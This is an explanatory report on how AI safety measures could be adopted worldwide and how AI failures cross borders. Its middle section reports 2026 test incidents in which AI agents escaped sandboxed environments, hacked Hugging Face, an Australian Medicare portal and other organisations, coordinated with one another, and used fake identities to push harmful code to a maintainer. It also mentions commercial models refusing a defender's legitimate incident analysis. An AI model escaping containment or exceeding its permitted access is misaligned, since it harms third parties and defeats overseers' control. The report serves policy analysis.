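# Worldwide Adoption of AI Safety Measures: Who Must Agree, and How Agreement Spreads

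## What it would mean for AI safety measures to be adopted worldwide

An AI safety measure is a rule or practice meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most of the measures that governments and researchers have proposed since 2023 concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people almost everywhere use them. The models reach users through software repositories, cloud services, networks, payment systems and a chip supply, the shared infrastructure on which many countries depend. Governments and researchers disagree about who must accept common safety measures. Some hold that every state must, some that two powers or a coalition would be enough, and some that the world needs no common agreement.

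Much of the disagreement comes from people using "adopted" to mean different things. It can mean that a minister has signed a summit text on a country's behalf, or that a parliament has passed a law with fines. It also matters which measure people have in mind.

### Three measures, and who has to act on each

Testing before release, for example, depends on the developer, the company that trains the model. The tests check whether the model can help someone break into a hospital's network or culture a pathogen, and whether it stays within the limits its developer set. Only the developer has the model at that point, so it must either run the tests or let outsiders run them. The host state, where the developer trains or runs the model, can make the tests compulsory and punish a developer that skips them. A user state, whose people rely on models made elsewhere, can do less. It can keep an untested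 model off its market, but that threat loses most of its force against an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

Incident reporting spreads the work more widely, because nearly every state has something to contribute. Harm shows up where people use a model, so a bank or a ministry in a user state may be the first to notice a failure, while the developer holds the logs that would explain it. The report and the logs are of little use without each other. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that governments should handle nationally whatever they can, but that incident monitoring is a cross-border problem. She suggested that countries detect and share incidents together instead of each building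 its own surveillance system.

A training limit, by contrast, would cap the computation used to train one model. Engineers estimate this by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations but does not forbid them, whereas a training limit would forbid models above its threshold. The developer would have to stop at the limit, the host state would have to check its data centres, and the states that supply chips could help by tracking where they go. The consent of a state without large data centres changes little until somebody proposes to build one there.

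Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiation of the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that some developing countries asked during the talks whether safety was a way of preventing access. She sees more agreement on risk management now, but says it is very new.

### Endorsing, joining, legislating, complying

A government that endorses a declaration publicly supports its text but takes on no legal duty. If endorsement counts as adoption, worldwide adoption has already happened more than once. In 2021, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, issued ethical principles that Dwan calls the most universally accepted of the hundreds of such sets. In 2024, all 193 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which, like the UNESCO principles, does not require developers to test anything.

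The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A state normally signs first, which signals that it intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It later ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament, and so formally consents to be bound. A state that missed the signing can often accede instead, which has the same effect in one step. A state that has consented becomes a party, with duties under the treaty, only when the treaty enters into force. Treaties commonly contain a minimum participation clause, which delays the obligations until enough states, or certain named states, have joined.

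The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how long an international agreement can take. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the text in May 2024 after two years of talks that included the EU and 11 non-member states, such as the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, according to the status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. No EU member state signed in its own name, but the EU's ratification covers their territory.

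The EU's ratification alone does not bring the convention into force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, five signatories must ratify, including three Council of Europe members, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the EU's ratification had been the fifth, that date would have been 1 September 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three Council members and one more signatory of any kind still have to ratify. Fifteen of the states that have signed are Council members. Since the convention is not yet in force, it strictly has no parties, although the Dutch table lists all the signatories under the heading "Party".

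Accounts of these stages are often wrong, usually because they overstate how much agreement there is. According to an August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), Britain, France and Norway had ratified the convention, and it would enter into force that November. But the treaty record shows no ratifications before May 2026. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented to the EU's signature by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU had already signed in September 2024 and still had to ratify.

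A second treaty has the same gap. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host. The number of founding members has since risen to 38. China was the first to ratify, in November, according to the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, which, as depositary, keeps the treaty's official record (Казаков, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Here too, one report has a date wrong. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as both the day the agreement enters into force and the date of the Russian decree accepting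 it, but a Russian decree cannot bring the treaty into force for the other 37 states.

National law turns a treaty into duties for companies, and it can come before or after the treaty is signed. The EU passed its AI Act in June 2024, before it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and says it will carry out the convention's rules on private actors through that Act. North Macedonia signed first, in May 2026. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that an analysis before ratification and a revision of national law are still to come.

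Two states can also join the same treaty and take on different obligations. The convention lets each state choose how to deal with private actors. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to them directly, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". This difference matters because private companies train most frontier models, and a count of the parties would not show it.

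The last stage is compliance, and a state can be party to a treaty for years without complying. The European convention against torture lets a committee of experts visit prisons and police cells. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the committee received extensive testimony of torture but could not go to Russia to check, because the Russian authorities would not cooperate even though Russia was still a party. According to Новини.LIVE's *Росія офіційно припинила участь у Європейській конвенції проти катувань* (2026), Russia was also the only party that consistently kept the committee's reports from publication.

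Verification would differ from one AI measure to the next. To confirm that a developer ran its tests properly, an outsider needs access to the model or at least to the test records. To check a training limit, an inspector needs access to data centres or chip purchase records. Incident reporting may be the hardest to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from the files when a company has left out a failure.

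States can also withdraw from treaties. Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025 that it would leave the torture convention, which sets a one-year delay, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026. A similar notice period in an AI agreement would at least keep a party from dropping a training limit as soon as it became inconvenient.

### Standards and pledges

Much of what people call adoption involves no treaty. A technical standard, for example, is a specification that experts agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. It might set out how to run a test or what an incident report must contain. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law, a contract or a large customer requires it. It can then bind firms in countries that never discussed it. Stokel-Walker notes that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunication agency, has argued that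 standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements.

A voluntary pledge is weaker still, because the company or government that makes it can stop when it likes, though doing so harms its reputation. Statements of support are weaker than pledges. When Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic called in September 2026 for developers to slow down until safety work and outside oversight could catch up, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis said they backed the idea, but they did not help work out the details. One advantage of pledges over treaties is that they can reach a developer within days.

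### Non-aligned states and holdouts

A non-aligned state here means one that is not committed to either the US-led or the China-led grouping on AI. The term does not refer to members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the organisation that grew out of the Cold War.

Membership lists are a poor guide to which states are committed, because some states join rival groups. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a technology alliance launched by the United States, and then became a founding member of WAICO, its Chinese rival. Nothing in the WAICO agreement forbids this, according to Сытник's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion article in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, but Washington has drafted a warning that states which join the Chinese system may lose their place in the American one. Singapore, already in Pax Silica, was still considering WAICO's invitation, and Bangladesh had settled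 for observer status. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists Georgia as a WAICO member, though Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention. It seems safer to treat a signature on either side as evidence of interest, and to call a state committed only when it has turned the other side down.

A holdout is any state that has not joined an agreement others want it to join. Superpowers can be holdouts as well as small countries with lax rules, and on AI the United States and China both are. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the military use of AI, 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed a set of non-binding principles, including human accountability for AI-driven weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China declined, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China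 refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. Officials at the summit said that a state that limits itself may fall behind rivals that do not. The United States has also signed but not ratified the Council of Europe convention, and China has not signed it.

### What states have agreed so far

The broadest early text is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised cooperation, but it set no specific obligations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss the subject. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries.

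| Instrument | Date | Membership | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Adopted May 2024, opened for signature September 2024 | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified (October 2026) | Binding on parties once in force; not yet in force |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Set up August 2025, first Dialogue July 2026 | UN-wide; 163 country delegations at the first Dialogue | None; evidence and discussion |
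| Military AI declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 countries, without the US or China | None |
| WAICO agreement | Signed from July 2026 | 38 founding members, none from the G7 or the EU | Treaty; many founders had yet to ratify |

The UN bodies in this table come closest to including every country, but they cannot oblige any of them to act. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the bodies' creation, expects no material change in the short run. Their first review, in 2027 or 2028, might give them more power. The two treaties have legal force but fewer members, and neither covers military AI. WAICO is limited to civilian uses, and the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence. None of the five instruments limits training, and the convention comes closest to one of the three measures by having its parties require testing before first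 use where appropriate.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, are able to slow AI development. These remarks are compatible, because Guterres was speaking about who should have a say and Dad about who is able to stop. Whose agreement is needed depends on the measure. A limit on training could begin with the few governments Dad described, but an incident-reporting system confined to them would miss failures that surface in other countries.

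## How an AI failure in one country reaches others

An AI system that malfunctions or is misused in one country can harm others because countries share infrastructure. The harm can spread through the sites where programmers everywhere download software and models, cloud companies that serve many countries, agents that act on foreign computers over the internet, and published model weights, which the developer cannot take back. Software downloads and large suppliers spread failures across borders long before frontier models existed, and those failures give a sense of the possible scale.

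### Software repositories and model-hosting sites

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download ready-made components, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI, which serves Python programmers, and models and datasets from hosting sites such as Hugging Face. A failure starts when somebody puts harmful code into a new package or one people already trust. Computers elsewhere download it, often automatically, because their owners have set them to install new releases. The code runs with the permissions of the program it belongs to, and nobody in the receiving country has to approve it.

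The costliest known cyberattack to spread from one country to others was NotPetya, which did not involve AI. In June 2017 attackers, whom the US and British governments later identified as Russian military, took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Its supplier was small and little known outside Ukraine. The attackers used the updates to distribute NotPetya, a program that destroyed data and copied itself across internal networks. It soon spread from foreign companies' Ukrainian offices to their headquarters. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, put its own loss at $250 million to $300 million. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House estimated the total at more than $10 billion.

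In 2026 an AI model did something similar on a far smaller scale. During a security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 treated the real PyPI registry as part of a simulation and published a package with harmful code there. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model had not targeted this company, but it obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The same could have happened to anyone, in any country, whose computers downloaded the package in that time.

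A break-in at a hosting site is more worrying than one at an ordinary company, because people all over the world run what they download from it. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets and verified that its published packages were clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), so the failure did not reach the site's users. OpenAI believes the agents were only looking for answers to a test. An intruder with other aims might have tried to alter the files that people download.

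### A few cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out computing power, so a hospital in one country and a bank in another may use the same company's machines. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that three American companies led the world market for cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025: Amazon with 30%, Microsoft with 20% and Google with 13%. Providers divide their data centres into regions to contain faults, but the regions share some systems, such as those that check users' identities or direct traffic. If one of these fails, customers in other countries lose service too. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted British banks and the website of the British tax authority.

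One supplier's mistake can spread quickly to many countries. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software runs on its customers' own machines, sent out a faulty update, which it withdrew 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, or less than 1% of those in use. Airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries had to stop work, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. A country's exposure depended on which products it used rather than its distance from the US, and China was almost unharmed because few organisations there used CrowdStrike.

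AI can add to this risk in two ways. Somebody can use a model to attack a provider, or the provider may be selling access to a model, so that an outage cuts off customers in many countries at once. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, includes frontier AI companies among the common providers whose disruptions and policy decisions can cascade across firms and jurisdictions. Like the makers of advanced chips, a large provider can therefore be a chokepoint, a supplier so hard to replace that whoever controls it can cut others off.

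There is little evidence so far of AI failures spreading through the cloud. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI work, and gained a base for later attacks. In late July OpenAI (2026) reported that it had found nothing elsewhere as severe as the platform-wide breach at Hugging Face.

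### Agents that act on foreign systems

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. An agent with internet access can reach a server abroad as easily as one nearby. It may find a weakness in the server and get in, even if nobody asked it to. The server's owner sees, at best, traffic from an unfamiliar address, and the agent's operator, who holds its logs, may be in another country. The 2026 cases below all happened during testing or internal research, where the models had fewer safeguards than their public versions.

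The largest incident was the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and agents that should have worked alone and offline found ways to reach the internet and each other. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). From 11 July the attacking agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published an account on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. The company linked it to the breach the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face has users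 around the world, but both companies are American, so the breach is a doubtful example of harm crossing a border.

The Australian case is clearer. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. This happened on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), and reports give both dates. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

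OpenAI was slow to report the intrusion, and the Australian government was slow to respond. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion on 19 September.

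Anthropic found its three cases after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest intrusions dated from April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic did not name the victims or their countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the harm crossed a border.

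The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately left internet access open when it ran one security challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of an alert on 28 July and found no resulting harm. It published its findings on 4 August, the same day that a second testing organisation reported incidents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

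| Case | Where the system ran | Who was affected | Time from intrusion to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's research systems | A US company with users worldwide | About 10 days; the victim had already detected it |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's internal research | An Australian government agency | 83 days |
| Anthropic's three cases | Test environment of an outside partner | Three organisations, countries undisclosed | About three to four months for the earliest; one not yet reached by 30 July |
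| AISI's runs | AISI's research systems, with US models | GitHub, an open-source maintainer and other users | At most 10 days |

By October, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Published weights that nobody can recall

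In all of these cases, someone could switch the system off. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it saw the problem, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Neither company could have shut down an open-weight model after its release. A developer can delete the original download page, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can pass it on or alter the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

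Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, concluded from this that a poor decision about access, made anywhere, creates risks everywhere, possibly permanently. Their argument is about what could happen, and they say that empirical evidence on the risks and benefits is scarce. The 2026 cases do not provide that evidence, because the developers of all the models responsible had kept the weights private. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon, though how far they lag behind the frontier is disputed.

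Open weights also help defenders abroad. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse an attack on its systems, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. A ban on publishing weights would have removed this option as well as the risk.

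### Finance, where the routes meet

Banks depend on the same software packages and cloud companies as everyone else, have public websites that agents can attack, and owe one another money every day. If an attack disables a cloud provider that several banks use, those banks stop making payments at the same time, and banks abroad that were counting on the payments run short of money even though nobody has attacked them. Customers who cannot tell which banks are sound may start withdrawing from all of them.

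The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of the dangers from frontier models and high asset prices. InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) reported that he regards the models' effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern for financial stability. Bailey wrote that a disruption can spread through common technology providers, shared infrastructure and cross-border business. It can do more damage where countries differ in their laws, cyber defences and ability to recover. Many jurisdictions have no protocols for developing, releasing or using frontier models.

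Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption at many firms at once, and gives the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI as context. None of the publicly identified victims of those incidents was a bank. The warning is based on how finance works and on what models have done elsewhere, and the FSB has not yet reported a case in which an AI failure spread losses from one country's banks to another's.

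### Where the failures began

An AI agent belonging to a company in San Francisco broke into an Australian government system. Australia has no frontier model developers, and its parliament could not have prevented the break-in by regulating every AI company in the country.

This evidence supports regulating the few known sources of these failures, but it doesn't show that every state must regulate AI developers. The models in all four cases came from two American companies. Rules from two governments would have covered every case in the table. The US government could have required those companies to seal their test environments and monitor tests as they ran, including tests hosted by outside partners anywhere, and the British government could have required the same of its own institute.

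The sample is biased, however, because most of the intrusions were discovered only when the operators searched their own records. OpenAI says it now spends more than $500,000 a day on such a review. A developer that does not search, or does not publish what it finds, will be missing from any list of incidents, so we can infer little from the lack of reported cases from China or elsewhere. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not written to the agency.

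NotPetya is evidence for the opposite view, since it entered through a supplier in a country that few people would have called a technology power. But the attack was deliberate, and safety rules for developers would have done little to stop it. Whether AI will become a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines everyone's safety, depends on how many states could run dangerous models.

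### Why user states can still need common rules

User states have another reason to want common rules, which would hold even if every dangerous model came from one country. The systems that AI agents break into belong to these states, and the states control how quickly those systems are repaired.

Patching, or installing fixes for known flaws, is the clearest example. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, and OpenAI reported them to the maker. Other customers of that product are not safe until they install the fix. *When machines attack* argues that frontier models shorten the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it, and names unpatched software as the main entry point for attackers in many incidents.

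Slow patching in one country can endanger others, because attackers can use a poorly secured system as a base. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents used two outside accounts with exposed credentials, one as a relay and the other to store data. An unpatched server could serve the same purposes. A common patching deadline would therefore protect a state's neighbours as well as the state itself. It could build on existing rules, since *When machines attack* finds that financial authorities are strengthening their current cyber rules instead of writing separate ones for AI.

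Reporting rules would have to deal with two kinds of delay. In the Australian case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the intrusion, and at least another 29 passed before it told anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay. Shortening the first would have required a rule that developers monitor their agents while the agents run. Neither rule would have prevented the email from sitting in a public inbox for a day and a half. To prevent that, each state needs a contact point staffed at all hours, and developers need to know how to reach it. A company with more than 100 victims around the world would also find it much easier to fill in one form than to meet dozens of different national requirements.

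Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Kwon told the hearing that the company had delayed to understand the facts first, but now thinks partial information is better than none, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Victims can have their own reasons for keeping quiet. The security chief of Services Australia said in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to agree that nothing about the breach be published without mutual consent. Publicizing a breach before it is fixed can attract other attackers, but the owners of similar systems remain unaware if it is kept secret. A common rule could require a prompt, confidential warning to the victim and other governments, followed by publication.

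Governments would also need some way to check what developers tell them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face breach for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But by OpenAI's own timeline, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed such activity later that month. A government that wanted to know why nobody acted sooner would have to rely on OpenAI's account.

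States may differ most in their ability to respond to an AI failure. AISI could contain its agents within an hour because it was running them. A victim needs the operator to stop the agent, and needs people and tools to find out what it accessed or changed. Hugging Face had its own engineers and hardware, and it later got access to OpenAI's cyber models through a programme for defenders. A ministry in a small state may have neither the resources nor the access, so Bailey's concern about unequal capacity to recover applies well beyond finance. States could pool investigators and agree in advance how a victim gets emergency help from a foreign developer.

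In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose text the Government of the Netherlands published. Neither Australia nor the United States signed. The signatories committed to information sharing and early warning, and the governments recognised a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses borders. The declaration sets no deadline for telling a victim, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

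## The case that every state must be covered

Some governments and researchers hold that AI safety measures must cover every state, because one developer not covered could cause harm worldwide. If a single laboratory could build a model able to design a pandemic pathogen or shut down payment systems, strict rules in 192 UN member states would not protect anyone from a laboratory in the 193rd. This is the weakest-link problem, in which the least careful state would set the level of safety for all the others.

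The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese experts, argues that one country's rules can hardly constrain AI and that no country can escape its effects. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for endorsing an international appeal on frontier AI in September 2026. He wrote that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

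However, most digital harm probably stays local. The EU's cybersecurity agency, cited by the World Internet Conference, recorded 11,079 incidents between July 2023 and June 2024. Only 322 (about 3%) were attacks that affected more than one EU member state. These figures are not specific to AI, but they suggest that the case for covering every state depends on rare, very large failures such as NotPetya.

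Strict rules in some states could also make the others more dangerous. A developer that finds testing slow or expensive could train its next model in a country that does not require it, and investors could back a company there instead. Some governments already compete for this business. In September 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the UN General Assembly that his country would limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents, offer tax incentives and promise not to regulate pre-emptively, according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026).

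A frontier developer would need chips, electricity and staff as well as lax rules, so offers like Milei's may attract only smaller firms. But rules can weaken even if no developer moves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that institutions that favour stronger safeguards may hold back because they fear losing ground to faster rivals. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that such competitive pressure makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. António Guterres also warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

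### Three kinds of public good

A public good benefits everyone once it exists, whether or not they helped provide it. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called AI safety a global public good and concluded that the world should work towards governing the risks together, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Calling it a public good is not enough to determine who has to contribute, because that depends on how the contributions combine.

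Economists had traditionally assumed that they simply add up. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If xᵢ is the contribution of state i and X is the amount that everybody ends up with, the three rules are:

- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. A tonne less of greenhouse gas counts the same whoever cuts it.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). On a low-lying island where each farmer maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch.
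- Best single effort, which Hirshleifer called best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). When several teams look for a vaccine, one that works is enough for everybody.

Under best single effort, everyone would rather free ride, waiting for somebody else to do the work. Waiting does not help under the weakest-link rule, because a farmer who lets his stretch sink to one metre has only one metre of protection himself. Building higher than his neighbours would be a waste, so he matches them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experiments that confirmed this pattern when players moved in turn. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best single effort. Players who chose at the same time found it harder to cooperate but still made some progress.

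This suggests that states would do their part once they trusted the others to do theirs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants every state to join. But while every farmer on the island wants to stay dry, a government that doubts the danger or expects to profit from lax rules has less reason to match its neighbours. Under the weakest-link rule, each participant has what Hirshleifer called a veto over the total.

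Of the measures under discussion, a training limit comes closest to following the weakest-link rule. If a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, one developer that exceeds the limit undoes the restraint of all the others. This risk exists only in states where somebody could train such a model.

Whether testing before release must cover every state depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Open-weight models are hard to keep out of any country, so testing them is a weakest-link problem too. If the weights stay private, a government can partly protect its people by blocking the service, even if other states do nothing. But blocking would not have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal from abroad.

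Incident reporting depends mostly on total effort. Each state that reports adds to what the others know, and a state that does not report leaves a gap without making the other reports useless.

Safety research depends more on the best single effort, since a team that found a reliable way to control a model could publish it for everyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models, partly because public goods tend to be underfunded. It predicts that a few willing participants, such as the US and British governments, will lead the project. Research can therefore start without most states, but a method protects people only if developers everywhere use it.

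### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why the number of uncovered developers matters. Suppose that each of them has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others, and that covered developers pose no risk at all. One uncovered developer gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and n of them all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

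1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, with five uncovered developers and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, with 50. The risk from five developers also reaches about 39.5% over ten years, so even a small gap in coverage becomes dangerous with time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of p.

The yearly chance would be much lower if the risks were strongly correlated. If all 50 developers relied on the same flawed method, so that in any year either all of them caused a catastrophe or none did, the chance would be 1%, the same as for a single developer. Competition could raise the chance. If the risks were independent but careless rivals led all 50 developers to cut corners, doubling p to 2%, the chance would be about 63.6%.

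It also matters whether one developer dominates. If the leading developer had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 49 had 0.01% each, the combined chance would be about 10.4%. Covering the leader alone would cut it to about 0.5%, while covering the other 49 would leave it at 10%. In that case, the consent of the leader's state would reduce the risk more than the consent of all the other states combined.

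When p is small, the total risk in the formula is roughly the sum of the developers' individual risks, so covering each additional developer makes the world safer. Going from 50 uncovered developers to five removes most of the danger, which is a better argument for a large coalition than for universal coverage. The formula matches Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule only if any uncovered developer would be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California believe something close to this about superintelligent AI, although their draft agreement would start with the United States and China.

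### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the appeal that Wong endorsed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

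Such an institution could bring universal coverage closer, but the signatories asked states only to explore it. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times (2026) noted. The signatories also did not ask for a limit on training.

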